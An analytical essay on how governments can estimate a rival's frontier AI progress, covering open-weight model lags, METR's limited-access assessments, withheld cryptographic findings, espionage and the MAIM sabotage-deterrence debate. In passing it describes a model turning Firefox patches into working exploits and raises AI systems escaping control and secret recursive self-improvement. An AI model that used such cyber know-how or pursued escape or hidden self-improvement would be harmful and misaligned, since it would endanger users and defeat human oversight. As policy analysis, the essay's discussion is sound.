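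For some decisions, the lag matters less than what the trailing model can already do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Anyone defending a government's computers has to prepare for such attacks whether the model is four months behind or seven.

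### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements start with a developer releasing a model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first. A foreign agency with an ordinary account would have tested a weaker version than OpenAI had built.

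Even outsiders invited to evaluate a model depend heavily on its developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. A foreign government could not expect a rival's company to provide any of this information or access.

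METR had much better access for its next study. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

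Inside access didn't produce a precise answer. METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

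METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under terms that let Anthropic first remove non-public information. According to the report, the company removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

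A Chinese agency that read the published version would learn that an outside team with access to internal records believed in a twofold speed-up, and that Anthropic has findings it considers worth hiding from competitors. The agency might already have noticed faster progress from public scores alone, but it could easily have attributed this to new data centres. METR had Anthropic's own figures, so it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The cause matters for a forecast because a chip shortage would end a speed-up produced by chips, whereas a speed-up from AI assistance could reinforce itself.

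The agency would have done worse with the company's own announcements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but short of a doubling. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two and a note that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it would have given a foreign reader a lower number than Anthropic's staff had in mind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of progress.

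METR measured a rate of improvement at only one company. A foreign agency would still not know how good Anthropic's best internal model was on the day of publication, or whether OpenAI's was better.

### The restricted cryptographic findings

Outsiders may learn very little about a specific ability, as the events of December 2026 show. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

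On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. A foreign agency could not have learned of the discoveries from the public record while the companies were making them, since no new building went up and no benchmark score changed. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A Chinese analyst would have had to consider whether the agencies disagreed, were addressing different audiences or wanted to be unclear.

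The announcements contain some clues. The companies said the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, so they are not mistakes in one firm's software. The newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. This suggests the flaws are in one of the older methods, though neither the statement nor the government named an algorithm. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan, which suggests they take the findings seriously. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, a third developer, perhaps a Chinese one, has good reason to think it could too.

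A foreign agency still can't tell when the models gained this ability, or measure it. It doesn't know how strong the models were, how much computing power the search took, or whether the weaknesses would let anyone read real messages. The US government probably knows much more, because the companies told it. If a Chinese company made a similar discovery and reported it only to Beijing, Washington would know as little as Beijing does now, or less, since the company might not announce the discovery publicly.

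In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details. A careful reader could have guessed from this that later, unreleased models would find something worse, but not what they would find or when.

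The two cases suggest that publication is a poor guide to progress in the areas that matter most to security. Developers can publish their discoveries while these are harmless, but have reason to stop once the discoveries become dangerous. An agency that counted a rival's published attacks on cryptography might therefore see the number fall as the rival's ability rose.

### When progress speeds up between assessments

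An estimate of a rival's position also goes out of date, and does so faster if AI does much of the research. For example, a developer might lead its rival by three months, measured at the old rate of progress. If AI assistance then doubles the developer's pace while the rival's stays the same, the lead grows by a month every calendar month and reaches 15 months after a year. An agency still using its original estimate would be wrong by a factor of five, even if neither side had built a new data centre.

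In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. By a simple extrapolation, he thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors that build better ones still, may be less than a year away. However, METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. Chinese developers can also use AI assistants, including their own, so the leader may not remain the only one speeding up.

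If both sides double their pace, the lead in ability stays the same but the rival needs only six weeks to cover it, so the gap in months halves even though the rival has gained nothing. This may already be affecting the figures. Raschka finds that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If the frontier was moving twice as fast by then, 64 days represent as much progress as 128 days did before, and the gap has barely changed. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, they represent about 90 days. In that case the Chinese companies did catch up, but by about 40 days at the earlier pace rather than 66.

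A similar problem affects the dating formula. If the pace of progress doubles, *g* rises from 10 to 100, and misjudging efficiency by a factor of 3 produces an error of three months instead of six. The smaller error in months doesn't make the estimate any better at predicting what the rival's model can do, because three months of the faster progress cover as much ground as six months did before.

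A developer might also stop showing its progress. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field. A company in that position might keep quiet because its best models would be worth more as researchers than as products, because its government might want them for national security, or because competitors who heard the news might speed up their own work. Secrecy would also be easier than it is now. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't discuss their work outside the company, and the company can record every message they send.

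The essay calls a secret explosion somewhat unlikely and gives good reasons: companies need customers' money, employees leak information, and the data centres are enormous. But the company would have built most of the data centres before the explosion began, and a data centre running AI researchers internally looks much like one serving the public. A company with far more computing power than its customers could be using might be a warning sign. To spot this, an agency would have to know how much computing power each public model needs. Developers rarely disclose that, and the company could lower the amount by serving a small model distilled from its best one.

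So far companies have mostly released strong models within months of training them, because sales pay for the next round of chips. An agency would want to notice if a company released nothing for a long time while still buying chips and employing its best researchers, although a failed training run would look the same from outside.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

American agencies know as much as they do about Chinese models because Chinese companies publish the weights. Beijing may now want more control over these releases. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not selling access through websites, apps or programming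 interfaces.

The draft treats open-source work leniently. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. So the draft doesn't look like an attempt to end open releases. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the exemption seems to protect existing models better than future ones. Even a simplified licence would let officials refuse an export or ask a company to wait. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

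The first test of the draft rules was encouraging for outsiders. A week after they appeared, Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and it did. But one release under draft rules is weak evidence of how officials will apply the final ones, especially to a model that is very good at cyberattacks.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing open weights. Doing so attracts users who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server, and it builds a company's reputation among engineers abroad. Those reasons weaken as a company catches up, because it can make money by selling access to a model as good as the best American one. Moonshot already sold access to Kimi for 12 days before anyone could download it.

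If the best Chinese models became available only through paid access, American testers could still query them, because the draft does not restrict such sales. But the testers couldn't remove the safeguards or run the models on their own machines, and the developer could monitor their queries and block their access. They would be closer to the position of Chinese analysts today.

Licensing could mislead analysts even if nearly every model were approved. If officials delayed one important release by three months, a comparison like Raschka's would show China falling three months further behind, even though Chinese development had not slowed. An agency would need to know both when the company finished the model and when it published the weights.

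## What spying can add, and how it can mislead

Spies might learn how a laboratory trains its models, how good its unreleased models are, and what its leaders intend to do with them. For example, a Moonshot employee could have told a foreign agency when the company finished Kimi K3.1 Pro, a date that no test of the released model can establish. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. The CIA has been trying to learn more. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in spring 2026 that the agency had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, which can cover chips, cloud computing and research, according to Government Executive (2026).

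### What each source could reveal

A human agent inside a laboratory may know an unreleased model's test scores, or which line of research the company has given up and why. But agents usually know only their own part of the work, and they report rarely because every contact is dangerous. If an agent reports every three months and each report takes a month to reach an analyst, the analyst's newest information is between one and four months old. That delay can be longer than the three-month gap the agency is trying to measure.

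Intercepted messages can reach an analyst much sooner. They might reveal a delayed chip delivery or a meeting with officials, but only in fragments, and they often lack context because colleagues seldom explain what they both already know.

Network intrusion could yield the most, including code, internal test results and model weights. An agency with the weights can run the model instead of relying on descriptions of it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, China had to steal the model to find out what it could do. But stolen files show the laboratory only as it was on the day of the theft, and the intruder may have lost access by the next day.

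These secrets go stale at different speeds. A test score loses most of its value when the developer releases the model, usually within months. A training method stays useful until other developers find it or something better. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report. At that rate, a stolen method that cuts the computing needed by a factor *k* is worth about

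8 × log₂ *k* months

of ordinary progress. A method that halves the computing is worth eight months, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth about 27. The advantage can end much sooner if a competitor makes the same discovery. Leaders' intentions keep to no schedule at all. They may last for decades or change in an afternoon.

### Secrets small enough to remember

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stealing model weights gives the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, but only with chips, data and good engineers. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, slides and people's memories.

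A handful of researchers may be the only people who know a new idea, but once it is in daily use, many engineers have to learn it. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise, whereas a small trick takes a few sentences to explain. Unfortunately for developers, the most valuable insights are not reliably the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism in the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. (Google published it in 2017, so nobody had to steal it.)

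Outsiders can infer some of a developer's insights from its products. Competitors learned from OpenAI's first reasoning model that the approach worked, even though the company kept many details private. Spying adds most when outsiders can't infer a method from the model's behaviour.

RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who considered human sources the most serious threat. They worried about recruited insiders and about loyal employees who say too much at conferences and parties. The main defence is to divide the work into compartments, so that each person knows only a part. The report illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing. A colleague, Dr Chen, chooses the training data and needs to know how the data affects the recipe's efficiency.

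| Security level | Meant to stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files | Very little |
| 2 | A skilled professional with up to $10,000 | The team's leader sends her a summary | Little |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | A colleague writes a summary that leaves out the technique, and software logs the transfer | Monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
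| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service, with up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her | Strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, with up to $1 billion | She doesn't know who holds the recipe, and security staff bring her a summary by hand | Isolated buildings, no remote work, possibly living on site |

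The highest security levels slow research because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which compartments are designed to prevent. Some of the buildings and staff checks would take years to arrange and might need the government's help. The specialists mostly agreed that strict secrecy works and that it hurts productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection justifies the lost productivity. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that some of the physical protection was necessary, while those from intelligence mostly thought it essential against a state.

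Compartments protect a recipe better than they protect the existence of a project. Suppose that a secret project has five compartments, and that a rival has a 30 percent chance of recruiting someone in each. If those chances are independent, the rival gets into all five with a probability of

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. Its chance of getting into at least one is 83 percent. The real chances would not be independent, because an agency that can recruit one engineer can probably recruit another. Even so, a rival that only wants to know whether the project exists, or how well it is going, has a much easier task than one that wants to copy it.

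### The evidence on American laboratories

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most alarming public account of security at American AI laboratories. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. After a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and researchers at leading AI companies, they concluded that all the American frontier laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher repeated an office joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese one, because China was probably spying on all its work.

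Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version has many blacked-out passages. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together could have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, but even if he is right, that doesn't show that anyone did. The brothers say readers should assume that the Chinese government knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies, but they have no specific information about which companies received them. Their own experience is better evidence that secrets leak. As independent researchers in 2020, they were already hearing about unreleased training runs from acquaintances in the industry.

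OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security "appear outdated", according to *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harrises agree that security at the laboratories has improved somewhat, but say it has not improved enough to stop a state. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, pointed out that criminal gangs had already stolen secrets from Nvidia, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than those gangs.

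Few thefts of AI secrets have been proved in court. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese companies. The FBI called it the first AI-related economic espionage conviction in American history, according to Splice Today's *America's AI boom comes with a national security question*. Convictions may be rare because such theft is rare or because investigators rarely catch it.

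In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government had not kept up with spying on US AI labs (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. The White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI, but it has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum technology.

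### Which side sees more

Chinese laboratories are probably harder for foreign spies to penetrate. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) describes China as a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. Officials told The New York Times that Chinese counterintelligence killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, and such networks take years to rebuild.

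American and Chinese laboratories also differ in their staff. By one count in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and many of them work in the United States. Very few Americans work in Chinese laboratories. The Harrises' sources say that Beijing pressures some researchers abroad through their relatives in China. Almost all of these researchers are presumably loyal employees, and the Harrises call their contribution to American technology invaluable. A laboratory that excluded them could lose more in talent than it would have lost to spying.

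Harris and Harris suggest that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does, because American intelligence agencies can't freely spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can. This was more plausible in 2025 than it is now, because American developers have begun telling the government about some of their most sensitive results, including the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026. Even if the suggestion is right, Washington could know little about OpenAI and still know a good deal about DeepSeek.

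American agencies get much of their information about Chinese AI from what Chinese companies publish, while American companies keep the same kind of information secret. Better Chinese spying might therefore only let China learn as much about American AI as America already knows about Chinese AI.

Chinese companies' behaviour is a further reason to doubt that Beijing has all the American weights and methods. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models through millions of queries. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. If these companies already had the weights and methods, they would have had much less reason to distil the models. But Chinese intelligence may be stealing the weights without sharing them. An American developer that sees from these queries which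 skills a competitor is trying to copy also learns where the competitor's own models are weak.

China most likely has better secret access to American laboratories than the United States has to Chinese ones. It is much less certain that China knows more overall, partly because any American successes would also be secret. The CIA reportedly gives American companies classified intelligence on Chinese AI, so it presumably has some that it thinks is worth sharing.

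### False signals

A laboratory or government may want its rival to misjudge how advanced it is. A state close to an important advance might understate its progress to avoid sabotage or tighter export controls, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work behind a drug industry. A state that is behind might exaggerate to deter an attack, as Khrushchev did about his missiles. A company might exaggerate to attract investors, and the same company might have reason to tell officials that it is short of resources. DeepSeek's founder may have been telling the truth when he complained about the chip embargo, but the complaint also suited anyone who wanted the embargo lifted.

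Accurate information can also mislead outsiders. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covered only the final run, and the company stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outside analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Anyone who took the smaller number for the cost of the whole effort would have greatly underestimated the cost of frontier AI.

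Security departments sometimes plant false information to catch their own leakers. In a *canary trap*, each suspect receives a slightly different false document, and the version that leaks identifies the source. The RAND report includes such traps among its measures for level 4. An agency's source in a well-guarded laboratory could therefore pass on an authentic document with false contents, believing it to be true. Developers also set traps for anyone copying their products. Lohn says that code leaked from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 included a routine for spoiling models built to imitate the company's product.

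An intelligence agency can test the technical secrets it steals, but it has no similar test for a report that a leader has decided to race for AGI. Its engineers can run stolen weights, or train a small model with a stolen method and see whether the method improves it. A method that works only on a large scale may fail that test, so the agency might discard a genuine secret.

A state that can read its rival's estimates can deceive it more easily, because it can see which falsehoods the rival believes. In December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* described a report that hackers suspected of being Chinese had got into classified systems at the CIA and FBI. If the report is right, American analysts have to consider whether Beijing knows what they think of its AI programme.

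### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that there will still be plenty of room for old-fashioned spies, even though AI will make both fakes and surveillance cheaper. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, not to be confused with OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan.

He imagines a government that hides every valuable phone call among ten AI-generated fakes. Only one intercepted call in 11 would be genuine. Software that caught 90 percent of the fakes and never rejected a real call would still leave one fake for each genuine call. An agent who knew that a particular conversation had taken place could pick out the real one, even without knowing what was said.

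Mulligan also expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical collection so cheap that every serious power will have it. He compares this to horse betting, where statistical models made a few gamblers rich. Once all serious bettors had the models, the advantage went back to people who were good judges of a horse. He thinks the advantage in espionage will come from what only people can supply, such as information about leaders' intentions or from computers with no outside connection.

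His article also contains much of the case against this view. With a language model, a dishonest source can invent a consistent career, plausible reports and convincing documents, which used to take rare talent or a government's help. AI can also search camera footage and travel records for signs of a secret meeting. Mulligan thinks this has limits because no security service can investigate every innocent-looking act, but he expects officers to have much less room for mistakes. Officers may also miss the importance of what they hear. They would report a remark about Chinese missiles but might ignore one about chipmaking equipment, so he wants all officers to have basic training in AI.

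Reports from human sources could thus become both more valuable and scarcer, as Mulligan accepts. The scarcity would probably hurt American agencies more than Chinese ones, since China watches its cities more closely than the United States does. His argument is most convincing for leaders' intentions, which are hard to learn in other ways. It is weaker for technical progress, especially if AI systems take over the research, because fewer people would then understand a laboratory's work and be worth recruiting.

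### True reports that experts disbelieve

A government's own specialists may reject an accurate report because they judge it by what they know how to do. In 1943, British intelligence received reports of a large German rocket. Britain's rocket engineers worked with solid fuel and calculated that such a weapon would be impossibly heavy, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, suspected a hoax. The Germans were using liquid fuel, and their rocket, the V-2, began hitting London in September 1944.

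The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose that in the summer of 2024 an agent had reported that a laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund would soon match a leading American model with 2,000 chips. An American engineer who thought the job needed 20,000 would have had good reason to call the agent a fabricator.

Experts can misread a rival's aims in the same way. Lohn warns Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on the most advanced models. He thinks China is trying to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. For example, Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips even when this caused shortages, apparently to help its own chipmakers. An analyst who assumed China was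 racing for AGI might read a true report of this policy as a bluff, or as a sign China had a secret supply of chips.

Chinese analysts face a similar problem. Private investment drives most American AI development, while state planning has a larger role in China, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). A true report that the White House did not know what OpenAI was building might therefore seem absurd to an analyst in Beijing.

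Assuming that the rival always thinks differently, as Team B did, would be just as careless. DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI, even if Chinese officials want something else. An agency therefore has to ask whose intentions a report describes, and whether that person or company controls the chips.

### Monitoring and copying look alike

A company that discovers an intruder in its network can rarely tell whether the intruder wanted to measure its progress or steal its work, because a spy with either aim would look for test results and training records and could use a copy of the weights. The company will probably assume theft, and its government may respond to the intrusion as theft.

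American officials have long held that states may spy for national security but should not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. Lohn remembers hopes that China would accept this distinction around the time of a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. The distinction is hard to apply to AI because the secrets that matter most to national security now often belong to private companies, and the CIA's reported briefings for American developers make it harder. Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) reports that on 9 December 2026 Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, accused American intelligence of blurring the boundary between security and competition. American officials have made much the same complaint about China for years.

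An agency that wanted only to monitor a rival could collect only test scores and withhold them from its own country's companies, but the target could not see this restraint. Harris and Harris give a peaceful reason for better American intelligence on Chinese AI. If Washington knew how far China had come, it might be able to decide against building a superintelligence it could not control. But they also recommend disrupting Chinese AI projects, so a Chinese security officer who had read their report and found an American intruder would have good reason to fear sabotage.

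## Acting against a rival's project on uncertain intelligence

A wrong estimate of a rival's progress does more harm if a government is prepared to attack because of it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes such a policy. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They argued that a country with sole control of superintelligence might overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals would anticipate this and sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would deter governments from making the attempt. They called this form of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

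The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation, MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks would probably begin with covert tampering that spoils training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres.

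MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Its authors expect frightened states to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone advises, and they want to make the sabotage less chaotic. They propose that governments discuss their red lines, agree on how sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities and eventually let each other verify what they are doing.

### What a government would have to observe

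To carry out the threat, a government has to learn several things about its rival while there is still time to act:

- whether the rival is making a bid for dominance or only serving customers;
- how big a lead the project would give it, since a rival that stays roughly level is much less of a threat;
- where the people and chips doing the work are, so that sabotage hits the right project;
- after an attack, whether the work has stopped or moved elsewhere.

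The rival also has to believe that someone is watching, or the threat will not deter it.

The proposal's clearest red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, rather than helping human researchers as they do now. A company could cross that line without anything changing outside its data centres. METR could not measure Anthropic's pace precisely even with the company's help, and a foreign agency would have to recognise full automation with far less access.

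### Four objections and the replies

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold finds MAIM compelling but doubts that either country could see enough to make it work. He set out four objections in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and Hendrycks and Khoja answered him and other critics a month later. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his centre funds it.)

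Arnold thinks agencies would watch the wrong things. The MAIM proposal focuses on chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data can matter as much, as DeepSeek showed. Hendrycks and Khoja do not offer a better list of signs, but they say security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can obtain the laboratories' information. This may be true of China watching American laboratories, but Chinese laboratories are probably harder for Americans to penetrate.

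Progress might also come too suddenly for an agency to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. But nobody has seen a recursion, and agencies would spend some of that time finding out about it. News from a human source can be four months old when it reaches an analyst. That delay would hardly matter if the recursion took three years, but if it took six months, the government would have two months left to check the report, decide and attack.

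Another difficulty is that the work is scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. For dispersed projects, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on future AI tools that could help with verification, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development still needs data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting a project against sabotage would take time it could not spare. This answer is good for large training runs but weaker for research that needs only a few chips.

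Arnold's last objection is that spying could itself cause a crisis. Each side would guard its laboratories closely and might spread false reports that it was behind, and neither could easily tell whether an intruder was monitoring its work or stealing it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job. Even so, an announced policy of sabotage would make every intrusion more alarming.

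Their broader reply is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least restrain governments' impulse to attack. A declared policy could still lead to more attacks based on mistaken evidence, because a government that has publicly threatened sabotage loses credibility if it ignores an alarm, and so finds it harder to wait than one that has made no threat.

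### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that AI fails four of them and may fail the other three:

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious point at which to act |
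| Visibility | Missiles are visible in time to respond | Work may be secret, or visible but hard to interpret |
| Attribution | The attacker is known | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not adopted the idea |
| Ability to strike back survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| The strike succeeds | Very likely | The developer may rebuild or move |
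| Control over the technology | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI system might escape control |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A preventive attack does not require an arsenal that survives a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They also think a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. But the automation of research is harder to recognize than a nationwide blackout. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the same American policy also counts against MAIM, because China would have to risk a nuclear response to sabotage an American laboratory.

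Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were even more critical. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The two countries would watch each other with near paranoia, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

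The RAND researchers also noticed that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the attack took place. Say that completing the project is worth *W*, stopping is worth nothing, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and does additional damage *D*. Racing is the better choice if

(1 − s)W > sD

If sabotage would do a rival no damage beyond the loss of its project, the rival can expect to gain by racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If the additional damage would be as large as the benefit of winning, any chance of successful sabotage above 50 percent should deter the rival. An effective threat therefore probably has to include harm beyond the project, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an undeterred rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing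 to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

Whether projects should have such protection is disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for keeping AI projects vulnerable, so that each side can stop the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr would rather disperse and fortify the data centres so that nobody gains by attacking, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. A laboratory left vulnerable to a foreign government's sabotage is also vulnerable to theft by that government.

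Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from IAPS, estimates how likely MAIM is to happen, assuming that the United States leads. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down:

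0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering them by ten gives 15 percent. Delaney doubts the first step partly because many influential people in China do not think today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also prefer to copy or steal American models. He adds that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete.

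Nobody in this debate has explained how an agency would recognise from outside that AI research had become fully autonomous. It is also unclear how long sabotage would delay a project with backup sites, or why a rival would believe a threat that might start a nuclear war if carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks about red lines. These talks could reduce misunderstandings about where the lines are, but they would not show either side when the other had crossed one.

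### How often an alarm would be right

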